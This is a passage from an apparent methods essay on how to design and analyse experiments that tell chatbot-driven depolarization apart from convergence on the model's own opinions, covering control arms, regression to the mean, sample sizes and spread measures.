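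Such a design can even make a chatbot appear to hold a position it doesn't have. Velez and colleagues had their chatbot argue against each participant's earlier view of UBI. Most participants supported UBI, so the chatbot argued against it with 903 people and for it with 519. If everyone had moved the same distance toward the side the chatbot argued, average support would have dropped by about 27% of that distance, as if the chatbot opposed UBI. They avoided this problem by counting movement toward the argued side as positive. That measure is right for a study of persuasion, but it discards whether support for UBI rose or fell, which a study of convergence needs.

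*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) compared chatbots that opposed, balanced or reinforced the views of 83 participants, and measured how many people changed their opinion. The share was highest with the opposing chatbot, at 59%, but this measure can't show whether people's opinions converged on a common position.

### What the control arm removes

Opinions can become more alike without any conversation. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) analysed two large international polls in which control groups only answered the same questions twice. Variance on the median question fell by 6.8% in the first poll and 5.8% in the second, and it rose on only 3 of the 115 questions. Goyal and colleagues attribute this to the survey itself, which prompts people to reconsider their views.

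Those losses lower the SD by about 3%. Researchers running a before-and-after study without a control arm would attribute that drop to the chatbot.

The control task determines which other effects the comparison removes. Hewitt and colleagues had their control group chat about travel, partly because half of their topics concerned AI chatbots, and using one could change people's views of them. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), the control chatbot debated whether cats or dogs are better, using the same model, interface and politeness rules as the political one. Unrelated chats like these remove the effects of answering twice and of using a chatbot, but not the effect of thinking about the policy. The recordings that Frantzi and colleagues collected do remove that effect, because their control group also had to put its views into words. A study large enough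 for a fifth arm should include both kinds of control.

### Choosing topics and participants

The researcher should choose a policy on which M differs from both the midpoint and the population's average. Ideally, the average lies between the other two. With the midpoint at 5, the average at 6 and M at 7, the ordinary chatbot raises the mean by 0.2 under convergence, lowers it by 0.2 under a pull to the midpoint, and leaves it unchanged under a pull to the population's average. If the average were 8, the mean would fall under both convergence and a pull to the midpoint, and the researcher would have to tell them apart by the size of the fall.

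It also helps to use several policies, with M above the midpoint on some and below it on others. A general tendency to agree with the survey's proposals would then raise the mean on every policy, while convergence would raise it on some and lower it on others.

How firmly people hold their opinions matters too. Velez and colleagues chose UBI because few Americans have settled views on it, which leaves more room for persuasion. Frantzi and colleagues chose feminism because it divides the British public, but they acknowledge that participants may have hesitated to express an unpopular view. A pull weight estimated on one topic may not hold for the other.

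The study also needs enough users whose opinions fall between the midpoint and M, but a sharply divided population may contain almost none. If opinions follow a bell curve with a mean of 5 and an SD of 3, about a quarter of people are between 5 and 7. A short screening survey can find more of them. The researcher then needs to measure their opinions again before the conversation, because people selected for one answer tend to give a different one the next time.

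### Free or assigned topics

In the central design, the researcher assigns the topic, because most people rarely discuss any particular policy with a chatbot unprompted. Velez and colleagues built a chatbot platform and let participants use it as they liked. Immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned UBI to only a third of the participants it was supposed to influence. The researchers then added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics in every arm. Even so, 40% of the participants the chatbot was supposed to influence had never encountered UBI when the eight weeks ended.

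Letting participants choose their topics makes the effect harder to detect. If only 60% of an arm discusses the policy, the arm's mean shifts by only 60% as much, and the study needs about 2.8 times as many participants (1/0.6²). Comparing only the people who raised the topic would undo the random assignment, because they probably care more about it than the people who didn't.

Assigning topics measures how strongly a conversation pulls on people's opinions, while letting people choose their topics also captures how often they have such conversations. Velez and colleagues measured both in the same sample and found that eight weeks of free use had about a tenth of the effect of one assigned conversation. Researchers need both measurements to predict the effect on a whole population.

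### Real people or simulated ones

Using language models to play the participants would make the experiment much cheaper. Burn-Murdoch's test for the Financial Times relied on them. But several 2026 studies compared simulated people with real ones, and their results are discouraging for this question.

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in Britain for their opinions on three topics before and after they read Reddit comments. Six models then simulated each person. When the models had the person's real starting opinion, five of the six showed no overall bias toward one side. But the models generally gave too many neutral answers and too few extreme ones, and they changed their opinions more often than people did, in smaller steps. When the models had to infer the starting opinions from demographic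 and personality data, their results no longer matched the human ones.

The excess of neutral answers is a serious problem because it looks the same as depolarization. Pohl and colleagues also warn of "simulation drift", in which each round of a many-round simulation starts from the previous round's errors.

Simulated people may also be too easy to influence, which would exaggerate convergence. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) created "digital twins" of 341 participants in an earlier experiment and showed them the same opinions from other people that the participants had seen. With 11 of the 12 models, the twins adjusted toward those opinions more consistently than the real participants had.

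How easily a simulated person changes their mind also depends on the model used. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) gave eight models posts from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView and asked whether a reply would change the writer's view. The real writers had recorded which replies changed their views. On a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with those records, the models scored between 0.08 and 0.18. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's errors were mostly accepting arguments that had failed, while GLM-4.7's were mostly rejecting arguments that had worked. A researcher could therefore get a high or low pull weight by choosing one model or the other.

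Newer models may do better, but they would first have to pass the same comparison with people. Until then, simulations are useful for rehearsing a study, for example to check whether a chatbot keeps to its assigned position. Velez and colleagues tested their instructions similarly, by replaying real participants' opening messages.

### Measuring again after weeks

People may move toward a chatbot's position and then drift back once the conversations stop, as anchoring predicts. In a pilot, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot presented it favourably were afterwards 0.17 SD more positive about it than those whose chatbot was balanced. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10 SD.

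If an effect shrinks to 60% of its original size by the follow-up, detecting it takes 2.8 times as many participants, and some will have dropped out by then. In this pilot, the number of respondents fell from 2,922 to 2,504. The researcher should therefore recruit enough participants to detect the smaller effect after dropout.

### Regression to the mean

An answer to a survey question reflects a person's lasting opinion plus some noise, such as their mood or a misread word. Among people who score 9, an unusually large share had their answer pushed up by noise. Their next answers will be lower on average even if nobody's opinion has changed, an effect called regression to the mean.

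Its size depends on retest reliability, the correlation between two sets of answers when nothing has happened in between:

expected second score = mean + reliability × (first score − mean)

With a mean of 5 and a reliability of 0.8, people who score 9 will average 5 + 0.8 × 4, or 8.2, when measured again. A pull weight of 0.2 toward 5 would produce the same average. A chart of extreme users becoming more moderate is therefore not evidence of depolarization without a control arm.

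The SD of the whole population can be used to separate the two explanations. Noise doesn't reduce it, because others move outward to replace the people who scored 9 and then came down. The test fails if the study recruits only people with extreme opinions, because the sample has nobody to replace them. *Regression to the mean* (2005), a methods paper in epidemiology, warns that regression becomes more noticeable in samples selected on their first score.

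Noise can also reverse the result for users between the midpoint and M. For example, if M is 7, users who first score 6 might average 5.8 the second time in the control arm. If the chatbot pulls users toward M with a weight of 0.2, those who talk to it average 6.04, which looks like almost no change but is 0.24 above the control arm. If it pulls them toward the midpoint instead, they average 5.64, which is 0.16 below the control arm.

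Reliability varies widely. In the control group that Frantzi and colleagues studied, the correlation between answers a few minutes apart was 0.94. Goyal and colleagues' results imply correlations of only about 0.4 to 0.5 for questions about the metaverse and generative AI, on which many people probably had no firm view. With a correlation of 0.4, people who first score 9 average 6.6 the second time. Averaging several questions about the same policy makes the answers more reliable.

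### The ends of the scale

On a scale that ends at 10, someone at 10 can only stay there or move down. Suppose half of a population is at 4 and half is at 10, and a chatbot's arguments would move everyone up by 1 point if the scale allowed it. The lower camp moves to 5 and the upper camp stays at 10, so the standard deviation falls from 3 to 2.5. The camps seem to have converged, although the chatbot pushed them equally.

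Some ways of asking the question put almost everyone near one end of the scale. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), participants rated their agreement with a language model's summary of their own opinion, before and after a conversation. People are likely to start near the top of this scale, so nearly any change will look like softening.

A researcher can check for this by repeating the analysis without the people who started near the ends. In the example, everyone who remains has moved up by 1 point, which shows that the push was equal. Frantzi and colleagues ran this check and also used ordered beta regression, a statistical model for scales on which answers pile up at the ends. Their results stayed largely the same.

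### Participants who guess the aim

Participants may work out what a study is about and give the answers they think the researchers want. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because the chatbot's stance reveals the study's aim and differs between arms. People eager to please would move toward 3 in one arm and toward 7 in the other, which is the same pattern that convergence would produce.

In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) changed what participants believed the researchers wanted in 11 standard tasks. Their estimated bounds on the resulting bias averaged 0.13 SD, which they consider modest. With an SD of 3 points, though, that is 0.39 points, about as large as the shift the central design predicts in each arm. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) tested for this bias in studies with over 12,000 participants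 and argue that online survey experiments are robust to it.

An effect can also weaken when participants guess the study's aim, since *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that people changed their opinions less when they knew a chatbot was trying to persuade them. To make the aim less obvious, Frantzi and colleagues mixed their question about feminism with others about social media and climate change. Researchers can also ask participants afterwards what they thought the study was for, and run the follow-up as a separate survey.

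According to *repeated measure designs in survey experiments*, an influential 2021 study by Clifford, Sheagley and Piston found that asking for opinions beforehand made estimates more precise without biasing them. This makes it less of a concern that asking before the conversation might also reveal the aim.

### Participants who leave

A chatbot that disagrees with people may lead some of them to drop out. In the first study of *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), 32 people dropped out of the arm in which a chatbot argued with them, 3 dropped out of an unrelated chat, and nobody dropped out of an arm in which people read a list of information. Technical failures can also add to dropout. In one study in *Just the Facts* (2026), 8 of the 26 people who left had never received a message from the AI because of a software error.

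Even a few dropouts matter if they hold the most extreme opinions. When opinions follow a bell curve, removing the top 1% and the bottom 1% lowers the SD by 6.5%, although nobody has changed their mind. If only opponents of a policy stop talking to a chatbot that favours it, mean support for the policy rises as well, which looks like convergence on the chatbot's opinion.

Researchers can detect this by comparing the first-survey opinions of the people who finished each arm. If the SD is lower in the chatbot arm, participants with extreme opinions have dropped out of it. *Detecting Heterogeneity of Intervention Effects* (Mills, Higgins and colleagues, 2021) ran this check on a trial of online therapy for depression and found no difference.

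The conspiracy study handled dropout in two ways. It counted the people who left as not having changed their opinions. It also calculated Lee bounds, which remove the most extreme answers from the arm that lost fewer people until both arms have lost the same share. This gives the effect under the worst assumptions about who left. Dropout can also differ by group when participants have to come back weeks later. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), women and Republicans were more likely to miss the second session.

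### How many participants the study needs

The usual standard is a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power. This means a 5% chance of reporting an effect that doesn't exist and an 80% chance of detecting one that does. The corresponding values from the normal curve are 1.96 and 0.84, which add up to 2.8. For a difference of d standard deviations between the means of two arms:

participants per arm = 2 × 2.8² / d²

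A mean shift of 0.1 SD, or 0.3 points when the SD is 3, requires 15.68/0.01, or about 1,600 people per arm.

To compare spread, researchers can take the logarithm of one arm's SD divided by the other's. *On the treatment effect heterogeneity of antidepressants in major depression* uses this measure to look for differences in how patients respond to a drug. For normally distributed opinions and arms of equal size, its standard error is about 1/√n, where n is the number of people per arm. This gives:

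participants per arm = 2.8² / (log of the SD ratio)²

If the SD falls by 5%, the ratio is 0.95 and its natural logarithm is −0.0513. The study needs 7.84/0.00263, or about 3,000 people per arm.

The next table applies both formulas to the central design, with an SD of 3 and no noise in the answers. It shows the means of the arms at 3 and 7, and compares the SD of either arm with that of the control arm.

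| Pull weight | Difference between the two means | People per arm to detect it | Fall in the SD | People per arm to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 220 | 20% | 160 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 880 | 10% | 710 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 3,500 | 5% | 3,000 |

Halving the pull weight roughly quadruples the number of people needed. Noise in people's answers raises the number further, because a chatbot can reduce differences between their opinions but not the noise. With a reliability of 0.8, a 5% fall in the SD of real opinions produces only a 4% fall in the SD of the answers, and the study needs about 4,800 people per arm.

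Measuring opinions before the conversation reduces the required sample sizes, because the researcher can adjust for differences that already existed. If r is the correlation between people's answers before and after the conversation, adjusting for the first answer multiplies the sample needed to compare means by 1 − r². With r at 0.8, this cuts 1,600 to about 570. The factor for comparing SDs is 1 − r⁴, so the same correlation cuts 3,000 only to about 1,800 and 4,800 to about 2,800.

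The test on users between the midpoint and M needs the most people. With a reliability of 0.8, these users' answers rise by 0.24 points relative to the control arm, while second answers have an SD of 1.8 among people who gave the same first answer. Detecting that rise takes about 880 such users per arm. If they make up a quarter of the sample, each arm needs about 3,500 people.

Existing trials are often too small to detect changes in spread. In the therapy trial that Mills and colleagues analysed, 210 people completed the follow-up. The SD was 17% lower in the therapy arm, but even that difference fell just short of statistical significance. Nestler and Salditt (2024, *Comparing type 1 and type 2 error rates of different tests*) found in simulations that every test they examined had low power in small and moderate samples.

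The formulas for the SD also depend on the shape of the distribution. A study of a population split into two camps needs fewer participants than the formulas give, while a study of one with most people near the middle and a few far out needs more. Nestler and Salditt recommend a randomization test, which reshuffles participants between the arms many times and counts how often chance alone produces a difference as large as the real one.

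## How to calculate the measures and read them together

A chatbot experiment records four facts about each participant: their opinion before the conversation, their opinion after it, their political party and their experimental arm. All the measures below use these facts and the model's position, M, and each measure misses something that another detects.

Bramson, Grim and colleagues (2017) distinguish nine senses of "polarization" in *Understanding Polarization*, and note that for any two of them, polarization can rise in one sense while it stays the same or falls in the other. Four of the nine matter for a single survey question: how far opinions lie from the overall average (dispersion), how far apart the camps' averages are (group divergence), how closely each camp agrees internally (group consensus), and how little the camps overlap (distinctness).

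### Mean shift, spread and extremity

The mean shift caused by the chatbot is:

mean shift = average change in the chatbot arm − average change in the control arm

The mean shift is a net figure, so a value of zero could mean that nobody moved or that two camps each moved a point toward the other. If everyone is drawn toward M, the shift should equal w × (M − starting average), so it will be zero if the starting average is already M, however strong the pull is.

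For spread, the researcher compares the two arms after the conversation:

SD ratio = SD in the chatbot arm / SD in the control arm

With 1,000 people in each arm and an SD of 2.0 in the chatbot arm and 2.5 in the other, the ratio is 0.80. The standard error of its logarithm is about 1/√1,000, or 0.032, so the 95% interval runs from 0.75 to 0.85. A ratio below 1 means opinions are closer together in the chatbot arm, but it doesn't show where they gathered or which camp moved.

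*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a study of whether conversations with LLMs change people's priorities among values, shows why the mean and the spread need separate tests. It measured spread as each participant's distance from the average of the rest of their group. People's values shifted first, without a statistically significant loss of spread. At a later measurement, spread had fallen by 7.6% to 22.4% in the groups that had talked to ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, and had risen by 11.5% in the baseline group. The difference between the groups therefore came partly from the rise in the baseline group, which a before-and-after comparison of chatbot users would have missed.

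Extremity is the average distance from the midpoint:

extremity = average of |opinion − 5|

Extremity ignores which side of the midpoint people are on. DiMaggio, Evans and Bryson (1996), in *Have American's Social Attitudes Become More Polarized?*, point out that counting extreme answers can't distinguish two opposed camps from agreement at one end of the scale. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* compared groups of 25 LLM agents with the same agents working alone. The groups ended up more extreme, but the other results suggest convergence more than a split into hostile camps. In 98 of 108 runs the groups had less variance than the agents working alone, and in 53 runs every agent that took a side took the same one.

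Extremity also depends on how the researcher codes "don't know" answers. DiMaggio and colleagues left them out rather than coding them at the midpoint, because not knowing about an issue doesn't make someone a moderate. Suppose a population is split between 2 and 8, and a conversation leaves a tenth of each camp too unsure to answer. Coding those people as 5 would lower extremity from 3 to 2.7, though nobody has adopted a moderate view. It is better to report the share of "don't know" answers in each arm separately.

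### Splitting the spread into two parts

Researchers should calculate the partisan gap as one party's average minus the other's and keep the sign. Hewitt and colleagues used the absolute difference, which is easy to compare across questions but can't fall below zero. When the parties hardly differ, chance differences between the samples will make the absolute gap look larger than it is.

The gap reveals nothing about disagreement inside each camp. For that, the researcher calculates each camp's SD around its own average. The two measures are connected, because a person's distance from the overall average is the sum of two distances, one from the person to their camp's average and one from the camp's average to the overall average. Squaring that sum and averaging over everyone gives:

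total variance = average variance within camps + variance between camps

Squaring also produces a cross term, but it averages out to zero because the distances above and below each camp's average cancel. If the camps make up shares p and 1 − p of the population:

variance between camps = p × (1 − p) × gap²

For two camps of equal size, the between-camp variance is a quarter of the squared gap between their mean opinions. Dividing it by the total variance gives the between-camp share, which is the proportion of the variance in opinions that party membership accounts for.

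Total variance can stay the same while the variance within and between camps changes. *Partisans Without Constraint* (Baldassarri and Gelman, 2011) reports that Americans' opinions on individual issues had become no more variable over two or three decades, while the electorate had become more partisan. In a made-up example, two equal-sized camps with means of 3.5 and 6.5 and an SD of 2 in each have a total variance of 6.25 (4 within camps plus 2.25 between them). If the means move to 3 and 7 and the SD within each camp falls to 1.5, the gap grows by a third, but the total variance is still 6.25 (2.25 within plus 4 between), so the SD of the whole population doesn't change.

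Researchers should define the camps by the party people named before the conversation. If they define them by people's first answers to the policy question, regression to the mean will shrink the gap between the camps even without a chatbot. With a retest reliability of 0.8, the gap between people who first answered below the average and those who answered above it shrinks by about a fifth.

For issues that don't divide people by party, *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering* (Young, Ackland and colleagues, 2026) offers an alternative. It uses an algorithm, k-means clustering, to sort people into groups with similar answers. The measure then combines how far apart the groups are, how closely the members of each group agree and how equal the groups are in size. In an experiment, the researcher should form the groups from answers to other questions in the first survey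 and keep each person in the same group throughout. Running the algorithm again afterwards could produce two groups that resemble the original ones but contain different people, so the researcher would miss anyone who had changed sides.

### Three ways to lose a fifth of the spread

Suppose the control arm has equal camps at 3.5 and 6.5, with an SD of 2 within each and a total SD of 2.5. Three different chatbots could each reduce the total SD to about 2.

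In case A, the chatbot explains each party's reasoning to the other, and the camps' averages move to 4.5 and 5.5. In case B, each camp uses a different chatbot, which expresses that camp's average opinion. The camps' averages stay the same, and the SD within each camp falls to 1.35. In case C, everyone uses a chatbot whose position is 7, and each person's opinion moves 20% of the way toward 7.

| | Control arm | A: camps approach each other | B: camps close ranks | C: pull toward 7 |
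|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camp averages | 3.5 and 6.5 | 4.5 and 5.5 | 3.5 and 6.5 | 4.2 and 6.6 |
| SD within each camp | 2 | 2 | 1.35 | 1.6 |
| Variance within camps | 4 | 4 | 1.82 | 2.56 |
| Variance between camps | 2.25 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 1.44 |
| Total SD | 2.5 | 2.06 | 2.02 | 2.0 |
| Between-camp share | 36% | 6% | 55% | 36% |
| Mean | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.4 |
| Extremity | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.68 | 1.65 |

(The extremity figures assume that opinions within each camp follow a bell curve, and ignore the ends of the scale.)

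The total SD falls by about a fifth for all three chatbots, and extremity falls by nearly as much. If a study reported only these two numbers, the chatbots would appear equally depolarizing.

In case A, party membership has almost stopped predicting people's opinions, although each camp is as varied as before. In case B, it predicts them better than before. DiMaggio and colleagues argue that conflict between groups is more likely when their averages are far apart and their members agree among themselves, because nobody can claim to speak for a divided group. In 1994, the economists Esteban and Ray similarly based a measure of polarization on both people's identification with their own group and their distance from other groups. By this reasoning, the population in case B has become more polarized even though its opinions are less spread out.

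In case C, every distance between two people has shrunk by a fifth, so the between-camp share stays at 36%. Only the camp averages and the mean show the direction of the pull, since they all rise toward 7.

### One peak or two

The shape of the distribution can reveal a split that the SD misses. DiMaggio and colleagues measure it with kurtosis:

kurtosis = average of (opinion − mean)⁴ / variance² − 3

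Subtracting 3 makes kurtosis 0 for a bell curve. It is positive when most opinions cluster tightly around one point, and falls toward −2 as people gather in two camps. In the example, kurtosis is −0.26 in the control arm, −0.01 in case A, −0.61 in case B and −0.26 in case C.

A chart would show two peaks only in case B. Two bell curves of equal size and equal SD combine into a single peak unless their averages are more than two SDs apart. In the control arm, the averages are 3 points apart, which is less than two SDs (4 points). In case B, two SDs are only 2.7 points, so the same 3-point gap produces a shallow dip in the middle. Case B therefore has two peaks where the control arm has one, even though its total SD is 19% lower.

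Kurtosis is sensitive to a few people with unusual opinions, since it raises distances from the mean to the fourth power. It also can't detect case C, because shrinking all those distances by the same proportion leaves kurtosis unchanged. It should accompany a chart of the opinions, not replace one.

When the camps are known, their overlap is easier to interpret. The Polarization Research Lab describes research that measured the common ground between Democrats and Republicans with an overlap coefficient. This is the share of the two groups' distributions that coincides, from 0 for complete separation to 1 for identical distributions. Here it is 0.45 in the control arm, 0.80 in case A, 0.27 in case B and 0.45 in case C. Like the between-camp share, it distinguishes case A from case B but does not change in case C, where everyone moves toward the model.

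### Estimating the slope and the fixed point

All the measures so far can come from surveys of different people before and after. Estimating the slope b requires two answers from the same people. The researcher fits a straight line to the second answers as a function of the first, separately in each arm, and then calculates:

b = slope in the chatbot arm / slope in the control arm

fixed point = control arm's average after the conversation + mean shift / (1 − b)

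In case C, the fixed point is 5 + 0.4/0.2, or 7. This is the same point as a/(1 − b) in the one-conversation rule, rewritten so that the control arm can remove the effect of noise.

With a retest reliability of 0.8, the control arm's slope is 0.8 even though nobody's opinion has changed, and the slope in case C is 0.64. A researcher who looked only at the chatbot arm would find the line crossing the diagonal at 6.1, nearly a point below M, and might conclude that people weren't converging on the chatbot's opinion. The correction divides 0.64 by the control arm's slope, which gives the correct slope of 0.8 and puts the fixed point back at 7.

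The slope alone barely distinguishes the three cases. Suppose that in case A everyone in a camp moves by the same 1 point, and that in case B everyone moves the same share of the way toward their camp's average. Without noise, the slopes for the whole population are 0.76 in case A, 0.79 in case B and 0.80 in case C. The fixed points are 5, 5 and 7, so they distinguish case C from the other two but not A from B.

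Fitting a separate line to each camp separates them all:

| | Slope within each camp | Fixed point, lower camp | Fixed point, upper camp |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: camps approach each other | 1 | None | None |
| B: camps close ranks | 0.675 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| C: pull toward 7 | 0.8 | 7 | 7 |

If two camps have different averages but the same fixed point, that is good evidence of a pull toward one position. This comparison also needs the control arm, because noise makes people's second answers regress toward the average of their own camp. Without that correction, an analysis would find something like case B in any population.

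The estimate of the fixed point becomes unreliable as b approaches 1, because it requires dividing by a number close to zero. Suppose the mean shift is 0.4 with a standard error of 0.1, b is 0.8 with a standard error of 0.04, and the two errors are independent. Fieller's method (the standard way to calculate an interval for a ratio) then gives a 95% interval for the fixed point from about 6.0 to 8.8. This interval includes M at 7 and excludes the midpoint, so the study can separate the two explanations.

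If the pull weight is only 0.05, the expected mean shift is 0.1 and b is 0.95. The estimated fixed point is still 7, but the errors are now so large relative to the pull that the interval covers the entire scale. An estimate that exactly matched the model's own position would therefore be luck. Researchers should always publish the interval, and should also plot the average change for each starting opinion in case a straight line fits badly.

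### Galton's fallacy

A slope below 1 means that opinions that start high tend to come down and those that start low tend to go up. This can happen without opinions getting closer together. Inferring convergence from the slope alone is called Galton's fallacy, after Francis Galton, who found that tall fathers tended to have sons shorter than themselves. Tall sons also tended to have fathers shorter than themselves, so the pattern doesn't show that men's heights were converging.

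Economists have made this mistake repeatedly. *Do Old Fallacies Ever Die?* (Friedman, 1992) describes the case of Horace Secrist, whose book *The Triumph of Mediocrity in Business* presented evidence that firms were becoming more alike. Secrist had grouped firms by their first-year results and followed each group's average, and the averages drew together. The statistician Harold Hotelling replied in 1933 that grouping the same firms by their final-year results would make the averages spread apart. Hotelling said the real test was whether the variance among individual firms kept falling.

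Economists now use two terms for this distinction. Beta convergence means that poorer economies grow faster than richer ones, which corresponds to a slope below 1. Sigma convergence means that the spread of incomes falls. Quah (1993), in *Galton's fallacy and tests of the convergence hypothesis*, showed that a regression of growth on starting income can give a coefficient of either sign while the distribution of incomes stays the same.

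The reason is that people's opinions also change in ways unrelated to where they started. One user reads an upsetting news story, and another gets an unusually persuasive answer. These random changes add new differences while the pull removes old ones:

new variance = b² × old variance + variance of the random changes

With b at 0.8 and a variance of 6.25, the pull reduces the variance to 0.64 × 6.25, or 4. If the random changes have a variance of 2.25, they bring the total back to 6.25. Two users chosen at random then disagree as much as before, on average, even though every user is drawn toward the fixed point.

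The spread can even grow. If the variance starts at 4 instead, the same slope and random changes raise it to 2.56 + 2.25, or 4.81. It keeps rising toward 6.25, where the pull removes as much variance as the random changes add.

Young, Higgins and Levy (2008), in *Sigma Convergence versus Beta Convergence*, found such a case in the incomes of 3,058 American counties. Between 1970 and 1998, poorer counties tended to grow faster, yet the SD of log income rose by 5.8%. Within states, the spread fell by a statistically significant amount in only 2 of the 50 and rose by one in 24. They also describe how spread can grow without random changes. Two economies that start with the same income but are heading for different long-run levels move apart as each converges on its own level. Two users at 5 would also move apart if one consulted a model at 3 and the other a model at 7.

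A slope below 1 is therefore necessary for this kind of pull to reduce the spread, but not sufficient. The slope shows whether something is drawing individuals toward a point, and the SD ratio shows whether the population is becoming more alike. Comparing the two shows how much new difference has appeared:

new variance, as a share of the control arm's variance = SD ratio² − b²

In case C this is 0.64 − 0.64, or zero. In the example where the spread didn't change, it is 1 − 0.64, so 36% of the variance is new. This new variance can include systematic movements that a straight line misses, as well as random ones.

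Hotelling's test has its own weakness, which Friedman credits the economist Moses Abramovitz with noticing. It assumes that measurements are equally accurate at both times. Suppose people's lasting opinions have a variance of 5, and noise adds 1.25 to the first survey but only 0.5 to the second, perhaps because people read the question more carefully. The SD of the answers falls from 2.5 to 2.35 even though nobody has changed their mind. A control arm removes this error if its participants also answer more carefully the second time, but not if discussing the policy with a chatbot is what makes people's answers more consistent. Researchers can estimate the noise in each arm by asking its participants several questions about the policy.

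### Distance to the model

The measure that seems to answer the question most directly is:

average distance to M = average of |opinion − M|

With M at 7, the average distance is 2.61 in the control arm, 2.36 in case A, 2.33 in case B, and 2.08 in case C. It is lower in cases A and B than in the control arm even though nothing in either case draws the population as a whole toward 7.

Using squared distances shows why:

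average squared distance to M = total variance + (mean − M)²

Any loss of spread brings people closer to M on this measure, whichever direction their opinions move. In the control arm, the variance is 6.25 and the second part is 4. In case A, the variance drops by 2 and the second part stays at 4. In case C, the variance drops by 2.25 and the second part falls to 2.56. Researchers should report the two parts separately because only the second depends on the model's position.

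A simple check is to repeat the calculation for the point on the other side of the starting average and equally far from it, which here is 3. In cases A and B, people get closer to 3 by exactly as much as they get closer to 7. In case C, the average squared distance to 7 falls by 3.69, while the average squared distance to 3 falls by only 0.49.

When people use different chatbots, the researcher should measure each person's distance to the position of the chatbot that person used. In case B, this would show that each camp is converging on its own chatbot's position, which the distance to a single M would hide. For the control arm, the researcher can measure each participant's distance to the position of the chatbot they would have used.

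### Which comparisons to fix in advance

A researcher who calculates eight measures and tests each at the 5% level has about a one in three chance of finding at least one false effect, if the tests are independent. Measures of the same opinions are related, so the exact risk differs, but the researcher will be just as tempted to report whichever measure changed.

Four comparisons are enough for the main analysis: the mean shift (positive when toward M), the SD ratio within each camp, the change in the partisan gap, and whether the interval for the fixed point includes M and excludes both the midpoint and the population's average. The researcher should register these comparisons before collecting data, along with the value of M, the definition of the camps, the treatment of "don't know" answers and the follow-up date. The remaining measures can help explain the results.

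If any of the four tests could count as a finding by itself, the significance threshold needs to be stricter. The Holm correction, which *Deflecting the Value Compass* used, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one less than that number, and so on until a p-value is above its threshold.

Every comparison should be with the control group. In an analysis planned in advance, Hewitt and colleagues found that the SD rose after people discussed policies with a chatbot. The rise was statistically significant compared with the same people's earlier answers (p < 0.01), but not compared with the control group (p = 0.07). Only the comparison with the control group tests the chatbot's effect, and its result leaves open whether the conversations increased the spread.

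The researcher also has to decide in advance what counts as no change, because a result that isn't statistically significant may only mean the study was small. If a change of less than 5% in the SD is too small to matter, the whole interval for the ratio has to lie between 0.95 and 1.05 before the researcher can call the spread unchanged. With 1,000 people per arm, the interval extends about 6% in each direction, so even an estimated ratio of exactly 1 wouldn't be enough.

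### Reading the pattern

The table below applies when M is above the population's average and that average is at or above the midpoint. Each entry is a difference from the control arm.

| Mean shift | Spread within camps | Partisan gap | Distance to M | What the pattern suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toward M | Falls in both | Falls | Falls | Convergence on the model, if the fixed point's interval includes M and excludes the midpoint and the average |
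| None | Unchanged | Falls | Falls | Depolarization between the parties (case A) |
| None | Falls in both | Unchanged | Falls | Each camp growing more uniform (case B) |
| None | Falls in both | Falls | Falls | A pull to the population's average |
| Away from M | Falls in both | Falls | Can go either way | A pull to the midpoint, if the average is above it |
| Toward M | Unchanged | Unchanged | Falls | An equal push toward the model's side, without convergence |
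| None | Falls in both | Grows | Can go either way | Camps converging on different models |
| None | Grows in both | Grows | Grows | A chatbot that exaggerates its users' opinions |
| Toward M | Falls in one only | Falls | Falls | Undecided: a pull to M or to the midpoint that moved only one camp |
| Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Falls | Undecided: almost any loss of spread does this |
| Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Undecided: no effect, effects that cancel out or too few participants |

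If the average is at the midpoint, the fourth row fits a pull toward the average or toward the midpoint. If M is there too, the row also fits convergence on the model.

Sometimes the lines fitted within each camp can settle an undecided pattern. Suppose only the lower camp in the example moves, with a pull weight of 0.2. Its SD falls to 1.6 and the population's mean rises whether the pull is toward 5 or 7, but the camp's fixed point is 5 in the first case and 7 in the second. With half the participants and a smaller effect on the overall mean, the interval may be too wide to distinguish the two cases, unless the researcher planned the sample size for this comparison.

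If the mean moves away from M, a similar check is needed, because some users may still have converged on M. Users far below M may have ignored the chatbot, as in the earlier example of a confidence bound, while those above M came down. In that case, the upper camp's fixed point would still be near 7, and the average change for each starting opinion would be upward just below M.

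## What experiments with one conversation have found

Most researchers who test chatbots on political opinions want to know how persuasive the chatbots are, or whether they can reduce hostility between parties. Few try to distinguish depolarization from convergence on the chatbot's own opinions. The experiments are still relevant to that distinction, but each has only some of the features needed to make it.

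### Ordinary chatbots and deliberative polls

DeliberationBench is probably the closest existing test. It compares chatbots with deliberative polls. The political scientist James Fishkin developed these polls in the 1980s to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and information to consider it properly. The organizers ask a random, representative sample of citizens for their opinions and give them balanced briefing materials. The participants then discuss the issue in small groups, question experts who disagree with each other, and answer the same questions again.

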